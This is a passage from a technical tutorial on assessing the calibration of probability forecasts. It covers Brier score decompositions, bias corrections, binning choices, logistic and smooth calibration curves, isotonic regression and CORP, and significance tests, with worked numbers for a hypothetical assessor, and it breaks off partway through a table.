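Here $S_d^2 = \bar d(1-\bar d)$ is the variance of the outcomes, $S_f^2$ is the variance of the forecasts, $\bar f$ is the average forecast, and $S_{fd}$ is the covariance of forecasts and outcomes. The third term is reliability-in-the-large. For A, the equation is 0.194 = 0.2331 + 0.0771 + 0 − 2(0.0581).

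Yates considered the covariance central to forecasting skill. It equals $\bar d(1-\bar d)$ times the average forecast when the event happens minus the average when it doesn't. A's averages are 53% and 28%, a difference of 25 points. In Yates's basketball study, the subject with the best Brier score (0.176) gave home teams a chance 28 points higher, on average, in the games they won than in the games they lost. This subject's forecasts were 16 points too low on average and quite scattered, but their high covariance with the outcomes offset both faults. The subject with the worst score (0.369) gave home teams a slightly lower chance in the games they won. The average difference among all 38 subjects was about 7 points.

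The forecast variance counts against the assessor, but some variance is unavoidable for anyone who distinguishes between cases. Yates therefore calculated the smallest variance that would produce the same covariance, and treated the rest as excess. The variance of the basketball subjects' forecasts was about ten times this minimum on average, and the variance of A's is about five times the minimum. Not all of the excess is noise, because reaching the minimum requires giving one forecast for every case with the event and another for every case without it, which amounts to perfect foresight. If we relabelled A's categories with their observed frequencies, A would be perfectly calibrated in this record, but the variance would still be about five times the minimum.

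Setting this decomposition equal to Murphy's shows what reliability-in-the-small consists of:

$$\text{reliability-in-the-small} = S_f^2 + (\bar f-\bar d)^2 - 2S_{fd} + \text{Murphy resolution}.$$

A's reliability score is 0.00525 = 0.0771 + 0 − 0.1162 + 0.04435, where the last term is resolution. Because resolution is part of the sum, Yates described reliability and resolution as "algebraically confounded" and rejected an earlier claim by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff that they are independent. If three of the events among A's 10% cases had instead occurred among the 90% cases, with the same forecasts, resolution would rise from 0.044 to 0.065 and reliability would improve from 0.0053 to 0.0021.

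In that example both measures improve together. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes what seems to be the opposite relationship, in which better calibration accompanies worse discrimination. If two forecasters have the same Brier score on the same cases, then by Murphy's equation the one with better reliability must have worse resolution.

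Reliability-in-the-small depends on several terms, so it can improve for several reasons. Yates gave the example of people who receive feedback on their forecasts. They may only have shifted all their probabilities up or down, which corrects the average without any new insight into individual cases. Or they may have learned to scatter their forecasts less or to distinguish the cases better, which Yates would have found far more impressive.

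### Why the raw score is too high

In a finite record, even a perfectly calibrated assessor's forecasts differ from the observed frequencies by chance. Squared differences cannot be negative, so they add up instead of cancelling.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate. If the forecasts are right, the expected squared gap in a category is $f_j(1-f_j)/N_j$, the square of the standard error. Each category has weight $N_j/N$, so $N_j$ drops out, and the expected score is

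$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j f_j(1-f_j) = \frac{0.09+0.21+0.25+0.21+0.09}{200} = 0.00425.$$

A perfectly calibrated assessor using A's five categories would therefore average 0.00425 by chance, about four-fifths of A's actual score. This average depends on the number of categories but not on how the cases are divided among them. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) prove in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that with $K$ groups and $n$ cases the bias is at most $K/n$. For a perfectly calibrated assessor whose forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the bias is about $K/(6n)$, or 0.0042 when $K=5$ and $n=200$.

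The ECE has the same problem. With A's categories, a perfectly calibrated assessor would have an ECE of about 0.048 on average, compared with A's 0.06. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 images per sample and the customary 15 equal-width bins, and the measured error was consistently well above zero. They found that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models.

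Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, proposed a correction, which subtracts an estimate of the chance contribution from each category:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j\left[(f_j-d_j)^2 - \frac{d_j(1-d_j)}{N_j-1}\right].$$

For A, we subtract 0.00533, which leaves −0.0001. The amount subtracted is larger than the 0.00425 above because it uses the observed frequencies, which are closer to 50% than A's forecasts, and outcomes vary most at 50%. True miscalibration cannot be negative, but an estimate that is right on average must sometimes fall below zero when the true value is close to zero.

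The corrected score does not indicate that A is miscalibrated, but it is too imprecise to show that A is well calibrated. Even for a perfectly calibrated assessor with A's categories, the raw score has a standard deviation of about 0.003. The record is also weaker evidence of miscalibration than its raw gaps suggest. If the observed frequencies were the true ones, A's raw score would average about 0.0105 over many such records, twice its score in this record.

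Ferro and Fricker showed that the other two terms of Murphy's decomposition are also biased. The outcome variance is biased low, and resolution can be biased in either direction. Their corrections change A's outcome variance from 0.2331 to 0.2343 and its resolution from 0.0444 to 0.0402, and the three terms still combine to 0.194. They also proved that no decomposition can be completely free of bias. One obstacle is that a category with a single case contains no information about how much its outcomes vary.

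The correction spread from meteorology to other fields. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020), a paper on medical predictions, derived an estimator for grouped forecasts that turned out to be the same. In simulations where the true calibration error was zero, the corrected values were closer to zero than the raw ones. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, introduced the correction to machine learning and proved that it needs fewer cases than the raw score. The number needed for a given accuracy grows with the square root of the number of groups, rather than with the number of groups itself. The formula works for squared gaps, but absolute gaps have no equally simple correction. The jackknife, which leaves out one case at a time, is another way to estimate the bias.

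### Choosing the groups

A used only five forecast values, so the groups were obvious. But a statistical model may give 31.27% to one case and 31.31% to the next, so that almost every case has its own forecast. The analyst then has to group similar forecasts, and the result depends on the grouping.

The table shows how much A's reliability score changes when A's categories are merged in different ways. The last column gives the average score that a perfectly calibrated assessor with A's forecasts would get by chance.

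| Groups | Reliability-in-the-small | ECE | Reliability expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five values | 0.00525 | 0.060 | 0.00425 |
| 10–30%; 50–90% | 0.00375 | 0.060 | 0.00163 |
| 10%; 30–70%; 90% | 0.00330 | 0.040 | 0.00201 |
| All cases together | 0 | 0 | 0.00078 |

Using three groups reduces the ECE by a third. The middle group has an average forecast of 48% and an event frequency of 47%, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated, even though its 30% forecasts were five points too low and its 70% forecasts were ten points too high. Putting all the cases in one group measures only calibration in the large.

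Merging categories isn't always harmful. The two-group version combines categories whose errors are zero or in the same direction, so the ECE stays at 0.06 while the chance contribution falls by more than half. Reliability is then 2.3 times the average expected from chance, compared with 1.2 times for the five original categories. An analyst who tried several groupings and reported only this one would make A look worse than the record justifies, which is a good reason to choose the groups before looking at the outcomes.

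Grouping therefore causes two opposing errors. Chance differences raise the measured error, and cancellation within groups lowers it. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) includes a separate term for each in the bias of its binned calibration error. Finer groups reduce the cancellation but leave fewer cases in each group, so the chance differences grow.

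Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, grouping can hide miscalibration but not create it. To test how much it hides in practice, they recalibrated an image classifier's confidence and then evaluated it on 25,000 images from ImageNet. With the usual 15 groups, they measured a calibration error (the square root of the average squared gap) of about 0.02. Using finer groups, they concluded that the real error was at least twice as high. Finer groups also increase the upward bias, so a rise like this is evidence of hidden errors only if it is larger than chance would produce, and only the excess counts.

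Murphy's equation also fails when unequal forecasts are grouped together. With A's cases in two groups, the three terms add up to 0.2016, but the Brier score is still 0.194. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, showed that to get the Brier score, you have to add the variance of the forecasts within the groups to the three terms and subtract twice their covariance with the outcomes. For A, the amount added is 0.0151 and the amount subtracted is 0.0227. In 4,928 forecasts of whether the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal, the three terms exceeded the true Brier score by up to 25% when there were few groups. Stephenson and colleagues suggest counting the two extra terms as part of resolution, which then depends much less on the grouping.

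They also point out that forecast users sometimes see grouped probabilities. One seasonal forecasting system at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts issued its temperature probabilities in seven categories of unequal width, such as 0–10% and 20–40%. For people who receive only the category, those seven are the natural groups for checking reliability.

**Equal width or equal count.** Equal-width groups, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, are easy to read and remain the most common choice in machine learning. But forecasts often cluster, which can leave some groups with few cases. A confident classifier may put most of its cases above 90% and only two or three in some of the other groups. *h-calibration* (2025) doesn't apply the bias correction to equal-width groups because the correction is unstable when a group has too few cases, and its formula divides by zero when a group has only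 one.

Equal-count groups avoid this, and Roelofs and colleagues found them less biased than equal-width groups in simulations modelled on real image classifiers. But where forecasts are sparse, an equal-count group has to cover a wide range, which gives opposite errors more room to cancel. Equal-count groups can also split tied forecasts. Five groups of 40 would split A's thirty 70% forecasts between two groups, and the score would depend on which cases went into each group.

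The best number of groups increases with the number of cases, but more slowly. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derived limits on the bias and found the number of groups that minimises them. According to Chatterjee and Barber, that number is proportional to the cube root of the number of cases. The cube root of 200 is about 6 and that of 10,000 is about 22, but the theory doesn't give the constant by which to multiply them.

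Chatterjee and Barber tried several simple grouping rules on four language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and none worked in every case. They drew samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews and compared the results with a bias-corrected score from 50,000 reviews. With groups of about 20 reviews, the scores were too high at every sample size. Using ten groups worked well for two models but not for the other two, and the cube-root rule was still noticeably off for those two.

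Roelofs and colleagues use the data to choose the number of groups. Their method starts with two equal-count groups and increases the number for as long as the event frequency rises from each group to the next. It assumes that higher forecasts go with higher frequencies, so that any dip is due to chance. They then used it to choose between ways of recalibrating ten image classifiers. It led to the same choice as a more elaborate reference method for seven of the ten, while the usual 15 equal-width bins did so for three. The Ferro and Fricker correction was more accurate for perfectly calibrated models, and the Roelofs method was more accurate for miscalibrated ones, which makes it hard to choose between the two before knowing whether a model is calibrated.

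Chatterjee and Barber's own measure does not require choosing groups. It sorts the cases by forecast, multiplies each case's error (outcome minus forecast) by that of the next case, and averages the products. Chance errors in independent cases are uncorrelated, so for a calibrated assessor the expected average is zero and there is no upward bias. If neighbouring forecasts are wrong in the same direction, the average is positive. The measure can still miss miscalibration that changes direction between one forecast and the next. Chatterjee and Barber cite a proof that this kind of blind spot is unavoidable when forecasts can take any value in a range, because no method can then estimate the calibration error reliably without assuming something about how smoothly the event frequency changes with the forecast. Grouping relies on such an assumption too, because it treats the cases in each group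 as if they had the same forecast, while fitting a smooth curve makes the assumption explicit.

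## Fitting a calibration curve and measuring its error

The choice of groups can change a reliability diagram as much as it changes the scores. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 92 days of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width groups, and got three drastically different diagrams.

A fitted calibration curve uses all the cases to estimate the event frequency $c(f)$ at every forecast $f$. The analyst doesn't choose bin boundaries, but must assume something about the curve's shape. Logistic recalibration assumes a specific formula, smoothing methods assume that the frequency changes gradually, and isotonic regression assumes only that the frequency never falls as the forecast rises.

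### Logistic recalibration

In 1958 the statistician David Cox proposed a model in which the log-odds of the event are a straight-line function of the log-odds of the forecast:

$$\log\frac{c(f)}{1-c(f)} = a + b\,\log\frac{f}{1-f}.$$

Perfect calibration means $a=0$ and $b=1$, where $b$ is the calibration slope from the opening section. Harrell and Lee, in *Using logistic model calibration to assess the quality of probability predictions*, based a set of calibration measures on this model. They point out that a straight line in the probabilities themselves would be simpler but could give corrected probabilities below 0 or above 1.

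The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the $a$ and $b$ that make the observed outcomes most probable. Writing $L_i$ for the log-odds of forecast $i$ and $c_i$ for the fitted probability, this means solving

$$\sum_i (Y_i - c_i) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i L_i(Y_i - c_i) = 0.$$

The first equation makes the fitted probabilities add up to the number of events. The second makes the errors uncorrelated with the log-odds of the forecast. A computer solves the two equations iteratively, and the method works even if no two forecasts are equal.

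For Assessor A's 200 cases, the solution is $a=-0.15$ and $b=0.67$.

| Forecast | Observed frequency | Fitted logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 16.5% |
| 30% | 35% | 32.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 46.2% |
| 70% | 60% | 60.3% |
| 90% | 75% | 78.9% |

The standard error of the slope depends on how much information the cases carry and how widely the forecasts spread. Give each case the weight $w_i = c_i(1-c_i)$, and let $\bar L$ be the weighted average of the log-odds. Then

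$$\text{SE}(b) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i (L_i-\bar L)^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{71.9}} = 0.12.$$

A 95% confidence interval for A's slope therefore runs from about 0.44 to 0.90. It excludes 1, which is stronger evidence of miscalibration than the grouped check gave. The slope is more sensitive here because it combines all the gaps into one estimate of whether the forecasts are too extreme, and A's gaps fit that pattern well. If the gaps had followed some other pattern, the slope could have been close to 1 despite them.

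Analysts use "calibration intercept" for two quantities. One is the $a$ above, fitted together with the slope. The other comes from a second regression that fixes the slope at 1 and estimates only the intercept. This regression multiplies the odds of every forecast by the same factor, the exponential of its intercept, chosen so that the corrected forecasts add up to the number of events. Its intercept therefore measures calibration in the large, and is positive if the forecasts are too low overall and negative if they are too high. Harrell and Lee note that the correction has the same form as the simplest version of Bayes' rule, with a changed prior probability.

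A's forecasts add up to 74, the number of events, so A's intercept is exactly 0 when the slope is fixed at 1. When the slope is fitted too, the intercept is −0.15 (standard error 0.17), which describes the curve only at a forecast of 50%, where the log-odds are zero. A reader who took −0.15 as a measure of calibration in the large would wrongly conclude that A's forecasts were too high on average. This mistake is easy to make because R functions differ in which intercept they report. According to RDocumentation, `val.prob` reports the intercept fitted jointly with the slope, while `logistic_cal` estimates the intercept separately.

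A model can look well calibrated by the second kind of intercept and poorly calibrated by the slope. *Logistic regression has similar performance to optimised machine learning algorithms* compared seven models that distinguish type 1 from type 2 diabetes in young adults. With the slope fixed at 1, the intercepts were between −0.04 and 0.08, too small to change any forecast by more than about two percentage points. The slopes ranged from 0.80 to 1.50. The two highest were 1.41 for a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and 1.50 for a nearest-neighbour method, which means that those two models' forecasts were too moderate. With a slope of 1.5 and a joint intercept of zero, the event happens in about 89% of the cases given a forecast of 80%.

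Harrell and Lee used the model to separate these two kinds of error in forecasts of whether patients with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma would respond completely to treatment. They fitted two models to 110 patients, 50 of whom had responded, and tested them on 116 others. One model came from a stepwise search through 25 candidate variables, far too many for 50 responses. Both its overall level and its slope needed correction, and Harrell and Lee concluded that its extreme predictions could not be trusted. They built the other model after condensing the 25 variables into fewer dimensions, and it needed a moderate correction to its level but none to its slope.

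The main weakness of logistic recalibration is that its two coefficients cannot reproduce some kinds of curvature. The opening section described an assessor whose 40% and 60% forecasts were each wrong by ten points even though the slope was 1.00. The logistic curve for that record is almost exactly the diagonal, so the errors cannot be detected from the fitted coefficients. The method also fails for forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%, because their log-odds are infinite. A's record shows no sign of unusual curvature, since the logistic curve is within half a standard error of all five observed frequencies.

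### Smooth curves

Smoothing methods let the data determine most of the curve's shape. The most common in medicine is *loess*, or locally weighted regression. To estimate the event frequency at a forecast of 40%, loess takes the cases whose forecasts are closest to 40%, gives the closest ones the most weight, and fits a line or parabola to their outcomes. The height of the fitted line or parabola at 40% is the estimate. Repeating this at every forecast value traces the curve.

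The analyst still has to choose the share of cases used in each local fit, called the *span*. Austin and Steyerberg (2013), in *Graphical assessment of internal and external calibration of logistic regression models*, found that R's default of 75% worked well. They simulated samples of 500, 1,000 and 10,000 cases from models with known faults. The curves revealed when a model had left out moderate curvature or moderately strong interactions between predictors. They were less effective at revealing that a model had used the wrong formula to turn its predictors into a probability. The patterns were clearer in larger samples and when the event was more common.

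*Restricted cubic splines* are an alternative. They extend logistic regression by replacing the straight line with cubic pieces that join smoothly at a few chosen points, called knots, and become straight at the two ends. Unlike a loess curve, the resulting curve always stays between 0 and 1. Machine-learning researchers more often use *kernel* smoothing, which takes a weighted average of the outcomes near each forecast. A kernel that is too wide flattens sharp changes in the curve, while one that is too narrow makes the curve follow chance variation. The width used varies a lot in practice. Lane describes two calibration measures that use the same bell-shaped kernel, one with a width of 0.08 and the other 0.01.

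### Summarising a curve in one number

Several indices summarise the vertical gap between a curve and the diagonal. Frank Harrell proposed the largest gap,

$$E_{\max} = \max_i |f_i - c(f_i)|.$$

Austin and Steyerberg (2019), in *The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) and related metrics for quantifying the calibration*, proposed averaging the gap over the cases instead:

$$\text{ICI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |f_i - c(f_i)|.$$

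This is the expected calibration error with a fitted curve in place of the groups. They also defined *E50* as the median gap and *E90* as the 90th percentile, the size of gap that 90% of the cases don't exceed. A squared version,

$$\text{ECI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(f_i - c(f_i)\right)^2,$$

is the smooth counterpart of reliability-in-the-small. R-universe's *Package 'pmcalibration'* calls it the estimated calibration index and credits it to Van Hoorde and colleagues (2015).

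The table gives these indices for A, first using the five observed frequencies as the curve and then using the logistic fit.

| Index | Observed frequencies | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| ICI | 6.0 points | 6.3 points |
| E50 | 5.0 points | 6.5 points |
| E90 | 10.0 points | 9.7 points |
| $E_{\max}$ | 15.0 points | 11.1 points |
| ECI | 0.0053 | 0.0047 |

The choice of curve barely affects the average gap, but it changes the largest gap by about four points because that gap depends entirely on A's twenty forecasts of 90%.

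The same thing happened on a larger scale when Austin and Steyerberg compared four models for predicting death within 30 days of a heart attack. They fitted the models to 9,298 patients admitted between 1999 and 2001, using 33 variables, and tested them on 6,932 patients admitted in 2004 and 2005. Two were logistic regressions, one of which used splines to allow for curved effects. The others were a random forest and boosted trees, which add many small decision trees in sequence. The table gives the gaps between the predicted probabilities and loess curves, in percentage points.

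| Index | Logistic regression | Logistic regression with splines | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICI | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| E50 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| E90 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| $E_{\max}$ | 23.8 | 22.7 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

The random forest had the largest average gap (ICI) of the four models but by far the smallest maximum gap. The average is the better guide here, because a very large gap that affects very few patients hardly changes the average but can determine the maximum. The 95% interval for the plain logistic model's maximum gap ran from 8 to 45 points, and no pair of models differed reliably on the maximum. The two logistic models had lower ICIs than the random forest by about 1.3 and 1.4 points, with intervals that excluded zero. Their advantage over boosted trees was less certain, because those intervals only just reached zero.

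The comparison also shows that smoothers are unreliable where there are few cases. When Austin and Steyerberg switched from R's `loess` function to the older `lowess`, the plain logistic model's largest gap fell from 23.8 to 15.8 points, while its ICI changed by only 0.1. A reader should therefore be cautious about the ends of a smooth calibration curve. A histogram of the forecasts below the plot makes it easier to see which parts of the curve are based on enough data.

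A single average can hide where the errors are. Among patients with a predicted risk of 5% or less, the random forest was as well calibrated as the logistic models, with an ICI of 0.6 points. Above 10%, its ICI was 5.2 points, about twice that of the logistic models. Austin and Steyerberg suggest calculating the indices within a range of risks when that range matters most. They also think there is no universal cut-off for an acceptable ICI, because the consequences of an inaccurate prediction depend on how it is used.

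### Why the ICI is too high in small samples

A smooth curve doesn't escape the upward bias of grouped scores. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call the cause "folding": taking the absolute value of each gap folds negative errors over onto the positive side, so they no longer cancel positive ones. If the true gap is $e$, and the estimate is normally distributed with standard error $\sigma$, the expected absolute gap is

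$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-e^2/2\sigma^2} + e\left[2\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{e}{\sigma}\right)-1\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution (and the $e$ with an exponent is the usual constant, 2.718). With no true gap, this comes to $0.80\sigma$. A true gap of one standard error looks 17% too large on average, and a gap of two standard errors less than 1% too large. Folding therefore does most harm to well-calibrated models in small samples.

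Sadatsafavi and colleagues measured the effect with data from GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart attack treatments. They fitted a model to 8,830 patients and tested it on random samples of other patients from the trial. In samples of 500, the average ICI was 1.3 points, close to the 1.2 points that a perfectly calibrated model would have produced by chance. In samples of 32,000, it was 0.44 points. The model and the population stayed the same, so the fall came from the estimation, not from a change in calibration. The bias also distorts comparisons between groups, because a model that is equally well calibrated in every group will tend to have a higher ICI in the smaller ones.

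Their most effective correction multiplies every gap along the curve by the same factor. The factor is the one for which the shrunken gaps, with the estimated noise added back, would produce the observed ICI on average. In the GUSTO samples of 500, this reduced the average ICI from 1.3 to 0.67 points. Applied to A's five frequencies and their standard errors, it reduces the ICI from 6 points to about 2.8. In simulations with moderately miscalibrated models, the correction sometimes shrank the gaps too much, and the corrected estimates could then be slightly further from the truth than the raw ones.

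Corrections for folding do not remove errors caused by smoothing. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) calculated an ICI from the true risks of simulated patients, which removes chance variation in the outcomes. Even perfect forecasts had an ICI slightly above zero, because the loess curve could not match the true curve exactly.

### Isotonic regression

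*Isotonic regression* drops the assumption of smoothness. It finds the curve that minimises

$$\sum_i \left(c(f_i) - Y_i\right)^2$$

among all curves that never fall as the forecast rises. The solution is a staircase, and the height of each step is the event frequency among the cases on it. In effect, isotonic regression is a form of grouping that chooses its own boundaries, as *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it, and it has no settings to tune.

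The *pool-adjacent-violators* (PAV) algorithm finds the staircase. It sorts the cases by forecast, starts with one block for each distinct forecast, and compares neighbouring blocks from left to right. Whenever a block has a higher average outcome than the block to its right, the algorithm merges the two. It then checks the merged block against the one on its left, since the merged average may now be lower than that block's average.

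Suppose eight cases have these forecasts and outcomes:

| Forecast | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Isotonic curve | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 100% |

1. The outcome falls from 1 at 20% to 0 at 30%, so the algorithm merges these cases into a block with an average of 1/2.
2. The next case, at 40%, has an outcome of 0. This is below 1/2, so it joins the block and the average becomes 1/3. The case at 10% has an outcome of 0, so there is no violation on the left.
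3. The outcomes at 50% and 60% are both 1, which is allowed. The outcome at 70% is 0, so the algorithm merges the cases at 60% and 70%, with an average of 1/2.
4. That average is now below the 1 at 50%. The algorithm goes back and merges that case too, which gives an average of 2/3.
5. The last case has an outcome of 1, so it stays separate, and no violations remain.

The ends of this curve, at 0% and 100%, each come from a single case, which is a form of overfitting. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) warns that isotonic regression is especially prone to overfitting on small data sets. However, the curve can never fall, which limits how closely it can follow the data. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) shows that for $n$ cases with 0-or-1 outcomes, the curve can have at most about $0.88\,n^{2/3}$ steps.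 The paper's exact formula gives a maximum of 31 steps for 200 cases.

The observed frequencies in A's record already rise from 15% to 75%, so the algorithm merges nothing and the isotonic curve passes through the five points.

### The CORP method

Dimitriadis and colleagues built a complete calibration check on isotonic regression and named it CORP, for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and PAV-based. The reliability diagram shows the isotonic curve, with straight lines joining the steps. The accompanying numbers come from comparing three Brier scores, as in Siegert's version of Murphy's decomposition, except that the isotonic curve supplies the relabelled forecasts:

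$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{(\text{Brier} - \text{Brier}_{\text{iso}})}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{(\text{Brier}_{\text{base}} - \text{Brier}_{\text{iso}})}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\text{Brier}_{\text{base}}}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Here $\text{Brier}_{\text{iso}}$ is the score of the isotonic values and $\text{Brier}_{\text{base}}$ is the score of a constant base-rate forecast. The three terms always add up exactly, even when every forecast is different, whereas the terms in Murphy's equation don't when forecasts are grouped. Dimitriadis and colleagues proved that neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative, and that the terms equal Murphy's if the observed frequencies never fall as the forecast rises. A's frequencies meet this condition, so A's CORP miscalibration is 0.00525, the same as its reliability-in-the-small.

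For the rain forecasts in Niamey, where the base-rate forecast would have scored 0.244, the results were:

| Forecasting method | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre's ensemble of 52 weather simulations | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| The same ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Past climate | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Logistic statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

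The ensemble from a leading forecasting centre did worse than the base rate. The decomposition shows that the problem was calibration, since the ensemble's discrimination was second best. The isotonic curve was flat at 48% for all its forecasts between 40% and 81%. With only 92 days of data, some of the measured miscalibration in every row is probably due to chance. The CORP measure can't fall below zero, so it has the same kind of upward bias as the raw reliability score.

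Dimitriadis and colleagues also compared the isotonic curve with grouped estimates in simulations of 128 to 8,192 cases. The isotonic curve was closer to the true curve than the estimates from every grouping rule they tried, including fixed numbers of groups and numbers that grew with the sample. Its advantage was greatest when the forecasts took many different values and bunched in part of the range. But the simulated forecasts were all perfectly calibrated, so the event frequency always rose with the forecast, as the isotonic method assumes. Further simulations based on real data sets gave similar results, except that using very few groups did slightly better when the true curve was nearly flat.

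The CORP miscalibration term is the difference between two Brier scores. An alternative measure is the average squared gap between the forecasts and the isotonic curve. The two measures agree for A, but for the eight cases above the score difference is 0.063 and the average squared gap is only 0.013. Within each merged block, the forecasts rose while the outcomes tended to fall, so the forecasts have a worse Brier score than the block averages despite being close to them.

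The true miscalibration can lie between the results of the gap calculation and the score difference. In an insurance example, *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) found that the gap calculation was 19% too low and the score difference about 3% too high. The overestimate arises because the curve is scored on the same cases used to fit it.

Isotonic regression treats every dip in the observed frequencies as chance, even when the dip is real. The extreme case is Yates's second market analyst, whose stocks always rose when he gave them a 20% chance and never rose when he gave them 70%. If he used each forecast equally often, isotonic regression would merge the two into one flat step at 50%. CORP would then give him a discrimination of zero and a miscalibration of 0.315, whereas Murphy's decomposition gives a perfect resolution of 0.25 and a reliability of 0.565. Both CORP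 terms are 0.25 lower than Murphy's. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) proves more generally that the isotonic terms can never exceed the classical ones, and that some of the error that doesn't follow a rising curve is counted as lower resolution instead of miscalibration.

### Choosing among the methods

The choice of summary depends first on the number of events. If a record has fewer than 200 events or fewer than 200 non-events, the usual minimum for a curve, the safest summary is the logistic intercept and slope with their confidence intervals, because this requires only two estimates. A has only 74 events, too few even by the lower standard for a slope, so the confidence interval for its slope is very wide.

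When an assessor uses only a few forecast values, as A does, it makes sense to plot the observed frequencies directly. A smoother would add little, and the logistic fit can test whether the gaps between forecasts and frequencies form a consistent pattern. Isotonic regression is useful if the observed frequency sometimes falls as the forecast rises and those falls are based on few cases.

Loess or splines are good choices for plotting the calibration curve of a statistical model with hundreds of events and a different forecast for nearly every case. The ICI and E90 are more stable summaries than the largest gap, but the ICI needs a bias correction before it is used to compare samples of different sizes. CORP is better when different analysts must get the same result without agreeing on a span or knots, or when the aim is to split the Brier score exactly.

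Isotonic methods are a poor choice when there is a specific reason to expect a dip. For example, some people say "50%" when they mean they have no idea, and the event may then happen less often than when they say "40%". With enough cases at each value, the raw frequencies would show this dip, but an isotonic curve would remove it.

Drawing the logistic curve and a smooth or isotonic curve on the same diagram is often useful. If they nearly coincide wherever there are many cases, the intercept and slope describe the calibration well enough. If they separate in the middle of the range, there is curvature that the slope doesn't capture. A separation only at the ends, where a handful of cases determine the smooth or isotonic curve, is more likely to be noise.

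## Testing whether the probabilities could be perfectly calibrated

*Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) points out that even a perfectly calibrated assessor will show some measured error by chance, so the error by itself cannot settle whether an assessor is calibrated. A significance test estimates how often a perfectly calibrated assessor would produce a record at least as bad as the one observed.

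The *null hypothesis* is that the outcomes are independent and each event has exactly the probability given. The error $Y-f$ then has mean zero and variance $f(1-f)$, which we can calculate from the forecasts alone. The *p-value* is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. By convention, analysts reject the hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

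### Overconfidence and overdiagnosis

Hilden, Habbema and Bjerregaard (1978), in *The Measurement of Performance in Probabilistic Diagnosis*, developed measures of how far a diagnostic system departs from "perfect reliability" and tests of whether it could be perfectly reliable. They illustrated them with data from a study of computer-aided diagnosis of the acute abdomen (sudden, severe abdominal pain with many possible causes, such as appendicitis).

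They looked in particular for overconfidence, where diagnoses given a probability of 90% are right less than nine times out of ten, and for *size bias*, the overdiagnosis of common diseases. Hilden called size bias a small-sample distortion in the title of another manuscript. For example, if a program is trained on 500 cases of appendicitis and ten of a rare disease, some of the rare disease's symptoms may not appear in any of the ten. The program may then count those symptoms as evidence against the rare disease.

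Pooling all the diagnoses hides size bias from any check of the average forecast. Each patient's probabilities add to 100% and exactly one diagnosis is right, so the pooled average always matches the pooled frequency. The analyst has to test one disease at a time, for example with

$$z = \frac{\sum_i (Y_i - f_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i f_i(1-f_i)}}.$$

Under the null hypothesis, $z$ is approximately standard normal. Suppose a program gives each of 100 patients a 60% chance of appendicitis, and 50 of them have it. Then $z = -10/\sqrt{24} = -2.04$ and the p-value is 0.04, which is modest evidence of overdiagnosis. For Assessor A, whose forecasts add up to the number of events, this $z$ is 0.

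### Two tests that disagree about the same record

The *grouped chi-square test* compares the events in each category with the number expected. With $O_j$ events among the $N_j$ cases given forecast $f_j$,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_j \frac{(O_j - N_j f_j)^2}{N_j f_j(1-f_j)}.$$

Each term is a category's gap, measured in standard errors and then squared. If the forecasts are right, each term averages 1, and the sum roughly follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per category.

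The statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed a different test in 1986, based on the Brier score. If a forecast of $f$ is right, its expected squared error is $f(1-f)$. A little algebra shows that the actual squared error exceeds this by $(Y-f)(1-2f)$. Adding up the excesses and dividing by their standard deviation gives

$$z = \frac{\sum_i (Y_i-f_i)(1-2f_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (1-2f_i)^2 f_i(1-f_i)}}.$$

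The table shows both calculations for A.

| Forecast | Expected events | Actual events | Chi-square term | Excess squared error | Variance of the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 12 | 2.22 | 3.2 | 4.61 |
| 30% | 12 | 14 | 0.48 | 0.8 | 1.34 |
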